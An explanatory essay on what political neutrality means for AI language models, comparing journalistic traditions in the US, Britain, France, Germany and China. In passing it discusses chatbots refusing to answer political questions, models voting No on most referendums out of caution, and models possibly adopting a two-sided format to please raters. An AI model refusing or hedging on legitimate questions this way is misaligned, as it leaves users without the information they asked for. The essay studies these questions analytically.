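# Whose idea of neutrality AI language models inherit from political and journalistic traditions

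## What neutrality means and how a language model learns to answer

Political neutrality, for a language model, means answering questions about contested public matters without favouring one side. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a user's words; ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek all run on one. Many people now get political information from such programs, and governments and companies have begun to ask for neutrality explicitly. In July 2025 the White House demanded "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors, and OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each test their models for neutrality with their own methods. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that it remains unclear how to define neutrality for a machine. Journalists, broadcasters, regulators and parties have argued over its definition for much longer,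 and their answers differ from country to country. A model that answers political questions follows some version of their rules, whether or not anyone chose it.

Take a question that a user might type almost anywhere: "The government says its pension law will save money; protesters say it will not. Who is right?" At least four replies have some claim to be neutral (the law and the figures are invented):

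- "The government expects savings because people will work longer. The protesters expect extra spending on sickness and unemployment benefits to cancel them out."
- "Budget projections show savings for the first ten years and almost none after that, so the government is right about the near future only."
- "I don't take positions on current political disputes."
- "The law secures pensions for the next generation. According to the finance ministry, it will reduce spending from next year."

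Each reply follows a different neutrality norm, a rule for deciding what counts as a fair answer: report both sides, weigh the evidence, decline to answer, or pass on the official account. Each also has an obvious fault. The two-sided reply leaves the user knowing no more about the money than before. The reply that checks the claim ends up at least partly siding with somebody. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) recalls an argument from political philosophy that inaction favours the stronger party. By that argument, even refusing, which looks safest, favours the government, since its law takes effect either way. The official reply leaves out the protesters' case entirely, though an editor who thinks news should steady the public might not consider that unfair.

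The question also mixes a dispute about facts with one about values. Evidence can partly settle whether the law saves money, but whether the savings justify two more years of work depends on values. Stray and colleagues limited their study to value disputes, asking about support for carbon taxes but not whether the climate is changing, while real users don't separate the two so neatly in their questions.

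### Neutrality, objectivity, balance, impartiality

Neutrality means not favouring one side of a dispute. Fisher and colleagues define it in much the same way, but argue that nobody can fully achieve it because the midpoint between left and right is itself a moderate position, and the demand for neutrality already rests on values such as tolerance. They take the idea that neutrality comes in degrees from the philosopher Joseph Raz.

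Objectivity concerns the relation between a report and the world. The American newsreader Walter Cronkite called it "the reporting of reality, of facts, as nearly as they can be obtained", without the reporter's opinions. Maras (2013), in *Objectivity in Journalism*, quotes him and adds that objectivity is a set of procedures as well as a set of values. Reporters attribute claims, quote the other side and supply supporting evidence, many without a philosophical commitment to objectivity. A language model can also attribute claims and quote opponents, and a researcher can study how its answers follow these procedures without addressing what the model believes.

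Balance means giving opposing sides comparable space or weight. Impartiality is broader and means treating the parties fairly, which may leave them with unequal space. In *Neutrality in Mediation*, Bailey (2014) found that some writers on mediation use neutrality and impartiality as synonyms, while others treat impartiality as one aspect of neutrality. The Prindle Institute (2021), an American ethics centre, reserves "neutral" for a person with no prior view of the subject. A model trained on a large amount of text about pensions could hardly meet that definition, but it might still be even-handed, which the institute defines as giving due weight to both sides of a factual dispute.

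### Westerståhl's four requirements

The Swedish political scientist Jörgen Westerståhl avoided the dispute over how to define objectivity by starting from the rules for Sveriges Radio, Sweden's public broadcaster. The rules required *saklighet* (factuality) and *opartiskhet* (impartiality) but did not mention objectivity. Westerståhl divided each requirement in two in *Objektivitet i massmedier* (1977), and presented the division in English in 1983. *Between harm and sensationalism* (Wittchen, 2023), a study of Danish court reporters, gives the English terms: factuality consists of truth and relevance, and impartiality consists of balance (or non-partisanship) and neutral presentation. "Objectivity" is then just the name for these four parts together. Westerståhl added that the parts do not all apply to every story, and that balance is sometimes the main requirement and sometimes irrelevant.

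How much the truth criterion demands depends on what a journalist is reporting, though it sounds like the firmest of the four. When a broadcaster mirrors a political debate, Westerståhl wrote, truth requires only that it quote each party correctly. By that standard, the two-sided reply to the pension question is true even if the government's figure is wrong, as long as the government did give that figure. What the official reply attributes to the ministry is true in the same limited sense. Truth requires checking sources only when reporters describe events themselves, and a user who asks "Who is right?" presumably wants that check.

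Relevant information is what the audience needs to understand what is going on, such as an independent estimate of the law's cost. If the estimate clearly favours the government, it belongs at the top of the answer on grounds of relevance, but balance then requires something of equal weight from the protesters, who may have nothing comparable. Norway's public broadcaster faced an extreme form of this problem before the 1972 referendum on joining the Common Market. It had orders to balance its coverage over a very short period, and Westerståhl's study found that it did so day by day. When news came from one side, staff had to run out and get some from the other. Strict balance suits so few stories that Westerståhl often replaced it with non-partisanship, which gives every important party a hearing but allows unequal shares where the facts warrant them. The scheme also doesn't determine what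 is relevant. Westerståhl ended the 1983 article by suggesting that the scheme needed a theory of interests to deal with how much different news items matter.

Neutral presentation means that the reporter neither identifies with a party nor pointedly keeps a distance from it. In a report on pensions, this depends on small choices, such as whether to call a change a "reform" or a "cut".

A chatbot that refuses to answer breaks none of the four requirements. Westerståhl noted that the norms are mainly prohibitions, so a broadcaster can often avoid criticism by reporting nothing. The Swedish rules therefore also required broadcasters to inform the public and stimulate debate. A chatbot has such duties only if its maker or a law imposes them.

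Checking the claim against evidence raises another problem. In the same 1977 collection, the sociologist Karl Erik Rosengren objected that Westerståhl's studies usually judged one news outlet by comparing it with others, and so could miss a slant they all shared. He wanted comparisons with outside records, such as statistics and official documents. Westerståhl agreed that such records were valuable but cited the counterargument that they also rest on selection and interpretation. This matters for pensions because the projections that could test the government's claim often come from the government. In a country without an independent budget office, an answer based on checking the evidence may use the same figures as one that repeats the ministry's claim.

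### How a developer makes a model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs an enormous collection of text through a neural network, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. The network repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word. The training program compares each prediction with what follows in the text and adjusts the numbers to make the right word slightly more likely. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can continue almost any text. It can imitate many neutrality norms at this stage but doesn't consistently follow any one of them. Given the pension question, it might produce a newspaper analysis, a ministry press release, an angry forum post or another question.

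People who copy or translate text can carry over its political slant without meaning to. Westerståhl found that in Swedish coverage of the Vietnam War, the word "enemy" referred to North Vietnam or its allies in the South in just over 90 per cent of cases. He attributed this to careless translation of American copy, and the usage disappeared once someone pointed it out. Language models pick up wording from their pretraining text in the same way, but there is too much of that text for editors to read.

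Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions. People write or select good replies, and the developer trains the model to imitate them. Raters then compare several answers to the same question and pick the best one. The developer trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices and uses its scores to train the main model further. If raters keep preferring two-sided replies about pensions, the model will tend to give two-sided replies, probably on other disputes as well.

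The maker's written rules influence a model's answers in two ways. During training, a model can grade answers against a written list of principles, a method that Anthropic calls Constitutional AI. After release, the company can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before every conversation. Fisher and colleagues describe both as possible ways to make a model avoid political questions, and warn that system prompts often handle implied bias and coded language poorly.

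Researchers can copy an existing norm of neutrality into a prompt almost unchanged. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used several models to grade articles from Wikipedia and from Grokipedia, the AI-written encyclopedia of Elon Musk's company xAI. Because neutrality "admits many interpretations", the prompt gave an eight-part definition based on Wikipedia's policy. The definition included presenting significant viewpoints in proportion and not exaggerating fringe ones.

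Filters come last. They are separate programs that screen the user's question or the model's answer and can block either. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard are examples. Both serve safety in general, and in 2025 Fisher and colleagues knew of no classifier made specifically for political bias. They suspected that extra layers of this kind partly explained why GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet took sides less often than the openly downloadable Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek R1, but they called the reasons unclear.

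A country's habits can enter a language model through the training text, the raters, the written rules and the law. The training text reflects the conventions of whichever press the developer collected most of. The newspapers and broadcasters that raters grew up with influence what they judge to be fair. Company staff write the rules, often at a head office in one country. To comply with the law, the company may have to change its training text, rules or filters.

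The routes are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a model declines the pension question, the cause could be the ratings, a line in the system prompt or a filter that reacts to the word "protesters". *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports that understanding of where a model's political bias comes from is limited.

### Inheriting a stance, inheriting a norm

A stance is an answer's position for or against something. A model can learn a stance without learning the neutrality norm behind the answer, and vice versa.

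*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese developer, favours China, although it also rates some Western leaders highly. This finding describes the model's stance and leaves open what a fair answer would be for the model.

*The Neutral Mask* (2026) offers stronger evidence of a norm. It tested a model that had been through post-training on 84 prompts, and every answer set out several perspectives. It also used a probe, a simple classifier that estimates partisan leaning from the model's internal states. The probe placed almost all the prompts slightly on the Republican side, but the answers showed no such lean. Whatever the probe detected, the model was following a both-sides rule when it wrote. The result does not show whether that rule came from raters, examples or written instructions.

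Most studies measure stance, typically by making a model agree or disagree with statements from a questionnaire designed for people. In a much-cited 2024 study, David Rozado gave eleven political orientation tests to 24 models and found most of them left of centre. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) objects that such abstract tests are remote from the tasks people use models for. *The Neutral Mask* makes the more basic objection that a forced choice leaves no room for a balanced answer. If two models both lean towards the pension protesters, one might declare them right while the other sets out both cases. An agree-or-disagree item would score the two models alike, even though they give users very different answers.

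*The Neutral Mask* also suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of the format. That is probably too strong. Stray and colleagues had 7,434 Americans rate free-text answers, and the default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama won more approval on average from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side; only Grok's did not. So some left lean remains in free-text answers, at least as American readers see them.

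Still, questionnaire scores are an unreliable measure even of stance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) tested eight models in 14 languages under 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other settings. Most leaned libertarian-left on average, but their scores varied considerably with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the format. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voter questionnaire and then had models vote on actual Swiss referendums. They sided with the left on the questionnaire but came closest to the centrist parties on the referendums. Two models voted No on 83 to 94 per cent of the proposals, progressive and conservative alike, which looks more like general caution than a political leaning.

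Stray and colleagues write that only a few works have tried to define and measure neutrality itself, and that nobody argues that the zero point of an opinion test or the spread of public opinion is neutral. *Poli-Bias* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for tests of even-handedness, the treatment of opposing views and refusals. Fisher and colleagues had already tried a similar approach in 2025, when they put open questions to several models and sorted the answers by form into refusals, evasions, overviews of reasonable views and plain partisanship. Their questions focused on the United States.

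## Detachment, due impartiality and pluralism: the traditions of liberal democracies

An American news reporter could file the two-sided reply to the pension question almost unchanged. A British broadcaster would first assess how strong each side's case is and divide the space accordingly. In Germany or France, a newspaper could openly take a side, while a television channel would have to let several sides speak. Journalists in all four liberal democracies agree that they should get their facts right, but they disagree about whether each reporter, each broadcaster or the press as a whole owes the public fairness.

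### The American objectivity norm

American newspapers took sides for most of the 19th century. According to *The objectivity norm in American journalism* (Schudson, 2001), a typical Republican paper in the 1890s mocked the Democratic candidates in its editorials and often left them out of its news. It called Republican rallies "monster meetings" and frequently ignored Democratic ones. Democratic papers did the same in reverse. Adolph Ochs, who took over The New York Times in 1896, promised to give the news "impartially, without fear or favor". Popular histories often quote that promise but leave out the next paragraph, in which Ochs committed the paper to sound money, low taxes and limited government.

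Schudson doubts the common explanation among historians that technology and money caused the change. On this account, reports became terse and factual because telegraphing words was expensive, news agencies sold the same story to papers of every party, and publishers wanted readers from both main parties. A study of Wisconsin papers found that bias in campaign coverage fell sharply between 1880 and 1884, when the share of stories arriving by wire rose from 47 to 89 per cent. But bias had not fallen during the earlier rise from zero to 47 per cent. The papers with the highest circulation, Hearst's Journal and Pulitzer's World, were also fiercely partisan. And even if the telegraph did make prose drier, that doesn't explain how the habit became a norm, which required journalists to start blaming one another for slanted reports.

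Schudson dates that step to the 1920s. By then reporters had their own clubs, working methods and pride in the trade, and political reformers had made party loyalty look backward. Journalists also had new rivals in publicity agents, who had multiplied during the First World War. By 1920 one critic counted nearly a thousand "bureaus of propaganda" in Washington. Reporters wanted to set themselves apart from the agents and to share in the prestige of science, while editors needed rules to control their growing staffs. Newspaper editors formed a national society in 1922–23 and wrote in its code that news reports "should be free from opinion or bias of any kind". The rule worked best on junior staff; foreign correspondents, whom editors could hardly supervise, had more freedom to judge. A company that runs a language model has a similar reason to like simple rules, since no editor reads the model's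 answers before they reach users.

Under the norm of objectivity, journalists are expected to separate facts from values, report only the facts, represent each leading side of a controversy fairly, and keep opinion on separate pages. Reporters can still have opinions. The columnist Walter Lippmann argued in 1920 that a world so diverse could unite only around a method, "the unity of the disciplined experiment". For example, two readers who want different things from a pension system can still agree on how to check a figure. Schudson (2013), in *Reluctant Stewards*, also gives a democratic reason: journalists hesitate to act as moral guides because they believe that citizens in a democracy are their own stewards. Interviewed for WFIU's *Media Scholar Michael Schudson* (2019), he said that American journalists still mainly learn objectivity on the job.

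A reporter in this tradition would attribute the promised savings to the ministry and the doubts to the protesters. A good reporter would also find a budget projection and name its source. The reporter would leave the verdict to readers or to a columnist on the opinion page.

From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters also had a legal duty of this kind. Under the Federal Communications Commission's Fairness Doctrine, stations had to give reasonable time to controversial issues of public importance and air contrasting views on them, though they did not have to give each side equal time. A station therefore could not comply by avoiding controversial issues. The Supreme Court upheld the doctrine in 1969, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Newspapers faced no such scarcity, and in 1974 the same court struck down a Florida law that gave candidates a right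 of reply in print. When the Commission dropped the doctrine, it argued that the public now had many more outlets and that the rule had led stations to avoid controversy for fear of complaints. Since then, the American norm has rested mainly on professional habit.

### Ritual and false balance

Tuchman (1972), in *Objectivity as Strategic Ritual*, gave a less flattering account of that habit. Reporters work under deadlines, and a mistake can bring a libel suit or a reprimand. They can rarely prove that a story is true, but they can show that they followed procedures, such as quoting other people instead of giving their own opinions. Tuchman called objectivity a "strategic ritual" that protects newspaper staff from these risks. The two-sided pension reply fits this description well, because it would be hard to complain about even though it doesn't answer the question.

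A model could learn the ritual of presenting both sides without the professional ideal behind it. If raters mark down answers that annoy them, two-sided phrasing is a safe way to score well regardless of the evidence. The model in *The Neutral Mask*, which always gave several perspectives, may have learned to weigh disputes or just to follow a format. To find out, one would have to ask it about disputes in which one side is plainly wrong.

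The procedures do have a practical defence. Calling the other side sometimes turns up an error, and an outsider can check whether a reporter made the call, but not the reporter's private sense of fairness. American journalists also saw early on that procedure was not enough. Schudson writes that in the 1930s leading journalists and educators called for "interpretive journalism" because the world had become too complicated to report without explaining it.

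The best-known evidence that balance can do harm comes from climate reporting. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied coverage from 1988 to 2002 in four leading American newspapers (The Wall Street Journal, the Los Angeles Times, The Washington Post and The New York Times). They took a random sample of 636 articles, 18.4 per cent of the total, and coded how each treated the human contribution to global warming and what should be done about it, as ScienceBlog reported. On the human contribution, about 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to "both sides", a figure also cited in The Indypendent's *Warmed Over Facts* (2007). About 35 per cent presented both views but stressed the human role. Only around 6 per cent mainly expressed doubt about it, so almost all the distortion came from reporters who were trying to be fair.

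The trend in balanced coverage counts against the norm of balance more than the total does. From 1988 to 1990 the coverage focused on human causes, and the balanced accounts came later, as the scientific evidence was getting stronger. Boykoff and Boykoff attribute the shift to the growing politicisation of the issue. Reporters seem to have presented disagreement among politicians as disagreement about the climate.

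Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008) accepts that the study found a real problem in how journalists described the science, but objects to its second question. Boykoff and Boykoff treated "mandatory and immediate action" as a point of scientific agreement, so they counted balanced coverage of it as a distortion too. Climate scientists can establish what warms the planet, but a country's decision to respond with compulsory measures is a political choice, and reporters have good reason to present more than one side of it. This objection seems right, but it doesn't affect the 53 per cent figure, which concerns only causes.

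Defenders of objectivity can reply that a reporter who gives a fringe theory half the story has broken the norm, under which facts come first. That is a fair reading of the codes, but a reporter on deadline can count quotations much faster than judge a scientific literature, and the codes contain no method for telling a settled question from an open one. Pensions are harder than the climate because a budget forecast rarely has a scientific consensus behind it. If every independent projection shows savings for the first ten years, an even split on that point is false balance, though a reporter can still give both sides equal space on whether the savings justify two more years of work.

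### What "due" adds in Britain

British newspapers may take sides, and most do, but Parliament requires "due impartiality" from television and radio, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces it. Ofcom's *Section five*, part of its Broadcasting Code, defines impartiality as not favouring one side over another, and "due" as adequate or appropriate to the subject and nature of the programme. Ofcom's *Guidance notes section five* (2025) repeat the definition. Under this definition, broadcasters don't have to divide time equally or include every argument. What is due also varies with the type of programme and channel, what the audience probably expects, and how clearly the broadcaster signals its approach.

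The rules are stricter for more important subjects. News must always be duly accurate and duly impartial. On political controversies, owners of the main channels must not broadcast their own opinions, but they can achieve impartiality over a series of linked programmes. Presenters outside the news may give their views if their programmes also give adequate time to alternative viewpoints. On major controversies, usually those of national importance, broadcasters must include "an appropriately wide range of significant views" and give each its due weight, either in every programme or across clearly linked and timely ones. A national pension reform that had led to street protests would almost certainly count as major.

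In a 2023 letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom wrote that due impartiality does not mean "strictly impartial" or "neutral", and that the requirement exists so that audiences hear a diverse range of voices. The *Broadcasting Act 1990* had already made clear to regulators that due impartiality did not require "absolute neutrality on every issue or detachment from fundamental democratic principles". A presenter could therefore be impartial between Labour and the Conservatives while still favouring elections over a coup. Few definitions of neutrality for language models state the limits of impartiality as explicitly.

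The BBC took years to work out what due impartiality meant for science. In 2007 a report for its governing body, the BBC Trust, concluded that the evidence no longer justified giving equal space to opponents of the consensus on climate change. Four years later the geneticist Steve Jones reviewed the BBC's science coverage for the Trust and found that programmes still gave marginal opinions too much attention because they applied impartiality too rigidly. In 2017 the radio programme Today let the former chancellor Nigel Lawson say, unchallenged, that world temperatures had fallen slightly over the past decade, and Ofcom later found that the programme had breached the broadcasting code. In 2018 the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, told staff that they did not need to include outright deniers of climate change, any more than they would invite someone to deny a football result. Sceptics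 could still join debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do, a distinction close to the one Inkstain made in criticising Boykoff and Boykoff.

Somebody has to decide what "due" means in each case, which is an obvious worry. In March 2023 two Conservative MPs who presented a show on GB News, a right-leaning channel, interviewed the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, shortly before his budget. According to the law firm Wiggin, GB News defended the programme as "neither pro nor anti Conservative". One presenter had remarked that Hunt's policies might have suited a Labour government under Jeremy Corbyn, and the guests and members of the public had disagreed with one another. Ofcom found a breach because the disagreement was mostly between strands of Conservative opinion and included little of anyone else's. The channel's defence had some basis, since it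 had aired a real range of views, but the dispute was about which range due impartiality required.

British regulators and courts address this worry through procedure. Ofcom publishes its reasoning, and a broadcaster can challenge it in court. When the Russian state channel RT did so, the Court of Appeal had to decide how far Ofcom must look beyond the programme in question. In October 2021, Vos (2021), one of England's most senior judges, treated context as important. But according to Wiggin's summary, he found no express requirement that Ofcom consider other programmes the broadcaster had not linked to the disputed one. Without such a link, viewers can't be expected to find the programme that provides the balance.

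Under these rules, a broadcaster asked about the pension law would put the projections near the start and say plainly that they support the government for the first ten years. It would give the protesters' forecast less space if little evidence supported it, but would give their objection to working longer as much space as the government's defence. The broadcaster has less freedom than the American reporter to present a weak claim beside a strong one without comment, and is more to blame if it misjudges which is weaker.

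### Partisan newspapers in a plural system

Daniel Hallin and Paolo Mancini compared the news media of 18 Western countries in *Comparing Media Systems* (2004). They looked at the reach of newspapers, journalists' professional independence, the role of the state, and political parallelism, the degree to which a country's news outlets line up with its parties or political camps. From these they built three models:

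- The Liberal model describes the United States, Canada, Britain and Ireland, where commercial media dominate and the state mostly keeps its distance.
- The Democratic Corporatist model covers Germany and the Nordic countries, among others. Mass newspapers there grew up alongside strong parties and unions, and journalists developed firm professional standards without giving up those ties.
- The Polarized Pluralist model fits Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece, and France less neatly. Newspapers had smaller, more political readerships, commentary carried more prestige, and politicians intervened more often.

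Hallin and Mancini called these models ideal types and knew that countries fit them unevenly. They group Britain with the United States in the Liberal model although Britain's national newspapers are openly partisan, so the model does not contain a single norm of neutrality. The Nordic cases suggest that a newspaper can have both political loyalties and professional reporters, which tend to be opposites in the American account.

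Schudson offers some reasons why objectivity caught on later and less fully in continental Europe. Publicity agents were less prominent there, so journalists had less need to distinguish themselves from them. Europeans could also take a professional civil service for granted, whereas American reformers had to fight political parties to get one, and their distaste for partisanship influenced the press. Many European journalists already thought highly of themselves as writers and political thinkers, and did not need to seek prestige by association with science.

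By the American norm, an openly partisan newspaper can't be fair, at least in its news pages. In the continental tradition it can be, provided readers have a free choice of papers. At a hearing in the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house, a speaker traced this idea to an October 1984 constitutional ruling on the press, which treats readers as the people pluralism serves and requires that they can choose freely. The speaker illustrated the idea, which lawyers call external pluralism, with a newspaper kiosk. One paper on the rack calls the pension law an attack on workers, another calls it overdue, and a third complains that it doesn't go far enough. None of them is balanced, but the buyer can see where each one stands and discount its claims accordingly, and each paper has a reason to report what its rivals would prefer to leave out.

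Americans once made the same case. In the 1920s Joseph Cannon, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives, complained that the independent press had made political news worse. He recalled that in the days of party papers, correspondents friendly to the majority recorded its achievements and opposition correspondents were eager to expose its failures. The neutral reporters who replaced them, he said, preferred to write about a congressman's whiskers. The party press still depended on some shared standards. Schudson notes that partisan journalists typically reject lying and inaccuracy as firmly as objective ones do.

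The fairness of a newspaper kiosk depends on several papers surviving under different owners, and on readers at least glancing at the ones they don't buy. But many people read a single paper or none, and a rich owner can buy several titles and leave the rack looking as varied as before. European governments have responded by limiting media ownership and subsidizing weaker papers. These measures keep more titles in print but can't make people read them.

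In 1961, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court blocked an attempt by Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government to set up its own television company. The judges reasoned that frequencies were scarce and broadcasting extraordinarily expensive, so there could never be as many stations as newspapers, and broadcasting could not rely on competing outlets to provide a range of views. They ruled that neither the state nor any single group could control a broadcaster, that all the important groups in society needed a say in its organisation, and that its output had to show a minimum of balance, objectivity and mutual respect. This is internal pluralism, a range of views inside a single outlet. German public broadcasters still answer to councils that include churches, unions, employers and other groups.

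The court later allowed more variety. In 1981 it accepted that legislators could require private broadcasting to offer a range of views either within each station or across enough different stations. In 1986 it held that private channels could meet a lower standard of balance as long as public broadcasters supplied everyone with a full service. Critics objected that the councils supervising public broadcasters merely brought party politics into them. The court partly agreed in 2014, when it limited politicians and others close to the state to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national public broadcaster. Under this system, a German public broadcaster can air a fierce critic of the pension law without an opposing speaker in the same programme, provided its schedule as a whole leaves real room for the law's supporters.

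### The CNews ruling

France applies both principles to television. A speaker told another hearing in the Assemblée nationale that Arcom, the broadcasting regulator, must compose a plural set of channels when it awards frequencies. Each channel must also be plural in its own programming. For years Arcom checked this by counting how long politicians spoke. In 2021 Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, complained that CNews, a private news channel in the Canal+ group, aired too narrow a range of views, especially in debates on controversial questions. It also criticised how one commentator's speaking time had been counted. Arcom declined to act in April 2022 because it counted only politicians' airtime.

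On 13 February 2024, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled in *Association Reporters sans frontières* (2024) that media pluralism means pluralism both between outlets (external) and within each one (internal). Arcom, the broadcasting regulator, therefore had to consider the views of everyone who spoke on a channel, including hosts, columnists and guests. The judges did not find that CNews had broken the law, and they rejected the complaint that its many debate shows disqualified it as a news channel. They gave Arcom six months to reconsider the case, according to the court's summary, *Pluralism and independence*.

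Arcom then rewrote its test in a resolution announced in July 2024. It now looks for a "manifest and lasting" imbalance in the expression of opinion (Arcom, 2024). It considers the variety of speakers, subjects and viewpoints over at least one month for rolling news channels and three months for other broadcasters. Four organisations sought to go further and have fourteen channels and stations give each current of opinion speaking time in proportion to its weight in French society, but the Conseil d'État refused in July 2025. According to the Conseil d'État's *Pluralism in television and radio*, Arcom must judge the overall diversity of expression without assigning any speaker to a political camp.

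The new test produced its first formal notice against CNews two years later. According to Arcom's *Decision of 12 June 2026 issuing a formal notice* (2026), staff watched 168 hours of the channel's most popular programmes from March 2025, which accounted for more than half of its audience that month. They split each programme into topics and noted which views speakers expressed and whether anyone contradicted them. Five subjects dominated: security, the war in Ukraine, the left-wing party La France insoumise, relations with Algeria, and political life. On each, speakers broadly agreed in more than three-quarters of segments. Presenters often set out a position in an opening editorial and cut short panellists who departed from it. Across topics, Arcom saw "a single framework for interpreting current affairs", centred on the threat that immigration and Islam allegedly posed.

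CNews replied that it had invited many guests from different backgrounds, and submitted an automated tally that it said showed more than 550 distinct ideas or opinions on Ukraine alone. Arcom considered the number unsupported and, more importantly, irrelevant, since a channel can air hundreds of arguments that nearly all lead to the same conclusion. The older method of counting politicians' airtime had not revealed this problem either. In June 2025, Arcom had found no significant breach of the airtime rules at CNews for the first quarter of that year, which includes the month in which it later found a lasting imbalance.

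Airtime totals can mislead in another way, because they don't show when a party was on air. In June 2026 Arcom also put the public broadcaster Radio France on notice, as Electron Libre reported in *Sur France Inter, la jurisprudence construite contre CNews rattrape l'audiovisuel public*. Nearly 60 per cent of the speaking time that France Inter gave the far-right Rassemblement National, and over 70 per cent on France Info, fell between midnight and six in the morning.

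Counting airtime was at least hard to abuse. Szczepanski (2026), in *Pluralism of Opinions*, objects that Arcom has moved from monitoring airtime to evaluating ideas, with consequences far beyond one channel. The objection has force because, although the court forbade Arcom to classify speakers, Arcom can hardly say that one school of thought dominates without classifying what they said. Its president, Martin Ajdari, answered that requiring pluralism is not censorship, as Satellifacts reported in *Mise en demeure de CNews* (2026). There is a fuller reply in the notice itself, which lets a channel keep an editorial line, choose its subjects and run debates that lean one way, so long as a single school of thought doesn't crowd out the rest across the schedule. That leaves CNews much more freedom than a British channel would have on a major controversy. CNews rejected the findings and announced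 an appeal, according to Satellifacts' *CNews* (2026). In November, Merle (2026) reported in *Pétition contre CNews* that a legal battle over the channel was before the Conseil d'État and that its broadcast frequency remained at risk.

### One speaker with millions of listeners

These traditions place quite different demands on whoever is speaking:

| Tradition | What a single speaker must do | On the pension law |
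|---|---|---|
| American objectivity | Keep opinion out of the news, attribute claims, report each leading side | Quote the ministry and the protesters, and name the source of every figure |
| British due impartiality | Give significant views the weight that the subject warrants | Start with the projections, then set out the dispute over working longer |
| Internal pluralism (French and German broadcasters) | Leave real room for other views across the schedule | Let one guest attack the law and others defend it, in the same programme or another |
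| External pluralism (partisan newspapers) | Get the facts right and be open about taking a side | Argue for or against the law, and leave the reply to rival papers |

A language model could follow the first two rows in a single answer. The other two depend on an audience that can see more than one speaker or programme, but a chatbot user usually sees only the reply.

People can choose among chatbots as they can among newspapers, but the choice may be politically lopsided. Of the five chatbots that Stray and colleagues tested, American readers thought all but Grok leaned liberal. People also choose a chatbot for its price or its skill at programming, or because it came with their phone. Few models announce a political line, so users can't allow for a model's slant as readers of a party newspaper do.

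If a model is treated as a broadcaster, its answers could be balanced overall even though each user received a partisan one. Suppose a chatbot told half its users that the government was right about pensions and the other half that the protesters were. A regulator who sampled a month of answers, as Arcom sampled CNews, would find them balanced. A model therefore has to present a range of views within each conversation, much as British broadcasters covering a major controversy must do within each programme or a clearly linked one.

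Even that might not satisfy Arcom's test. A model could present two sides every time and still draw them from the same narrow selection, such as the ministry and the unions, without ever including the young workers who will pay for what both propose. If a newspaper leaves out a view, a competitor can profit from publishing it. But when one model answers millions of people, the same view is missing for all of them, and they are less likely to notice because their conversations are private. A researcher could look for such omissions by collecting many answers on one subject and checking which positions never appear, rather than scoring each answer for balance.

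A model could also show the user how several named newspapers of different leanings judge the law. This would restore some of the choice a reader has at a newspaper kiosk, though the model would still decide which papers to include.

How much pluralism a single model should offer may depend on how many serious competitors it has. The German judges of 1961 demanded internal pluralism from broadcasters because few organisations could get a frequency or afford a station. Training a leading model is also very expensive, so by the same reasoning the few companies that can do it should make room for many views within each model. But anyone with modest means can download an open model and adjust it to argue for a cause, which looks more like starting a newspaper.

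## Traditions in which news serves stability or development

An American reporter, a British broadcaster and a partisan French newspaper could all report the protesters' case against the pension law, because they expect citizens to judge a dispute by hearing people argue about it. In China, Singapore and many former colonies, leaders and some journalists also want the news to hold the country together or help it develop, and they judge a report partly by its effect on readers. Critics call this an excuse for shielding governments, and it often has been, but the arguments behind it deserve an answer.

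### The Party principle in China

On 19 February 2016 Xi Jinping, the leader of the Chinese Communist Party, visited state media and then told a meeting what the Party expected of journalists. *The Media Should Be Politically Sound* (Xi, 2025) is the official English text of part of the speech. It starts from the Party principle, which requires media run by the Party and the government to speak for the Party, follow its central leadership, avoid contradicting its decisions, and give no outlet to "erroneous ideas". Xi extended the Party's leadership to all platforms that help shape public opinion, and Chinese rules have since put similar demands on AI services.

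Xi considered it an error to ask whether journalists who speak for the Party can also speak for the people. In his account, the Party has no special interests of its own, so publicising its positions is the same as publicising the people's.

Chinese officials also expect "correct guidance of public opinion". Xi argued that every report conveys a standpoint through its content, style and tone, even if the writer only means to pass on information. He therefore said journalists should take the right standpoint and help the public tell right from wrong, in entertainment and advertisements as well as political news. He also wanted them to focus on what the official translation calls "constructive reporting". The China Media Project (2016), a research group that follows the Chinese press, translates the phrase as "positive propaganda", though the Chinese word *xuanchuan* also covers ordinary publicity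 and sounds less sinister than "propaganda".

By this reasoning, Western neutrality is an unacknowledged standpoint. Xi complained that Western media seldom discuss the root problems of capitalism, yet describe unrest in countries with other ideologies as a fight for freedom. He concluded that the Party should choose the media's viewpoint, whereas Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree.

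He called truth the lifeblood of reporting and criticised stories full of exaggeration and empty slogans. But he also argued that accurate facts can add up to a false picture. In a country of more than 1.3 billion people, something goes wrong every day, and a newspaper that reported only those events would mislead its readers even if every story were accurate. Liberal journalists can't easily dismiss this argument, since American climate coverage misled readers with accurate quotations.

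To apply the argument, though, a journalist needs an independent way to find out what the whole picture looks like. Xi settled that question in advance by saying that the positive is the mainstream of Chinese society and the negative is at its fringes. Reporters who start from that premise can't discover that it is wrong. David Bandurski makes a similar objection in the China Media Project's *When is a fact a fact in China* (2016), arguing that the Party uses its own "macro-perspective" to decide what counts as factual.

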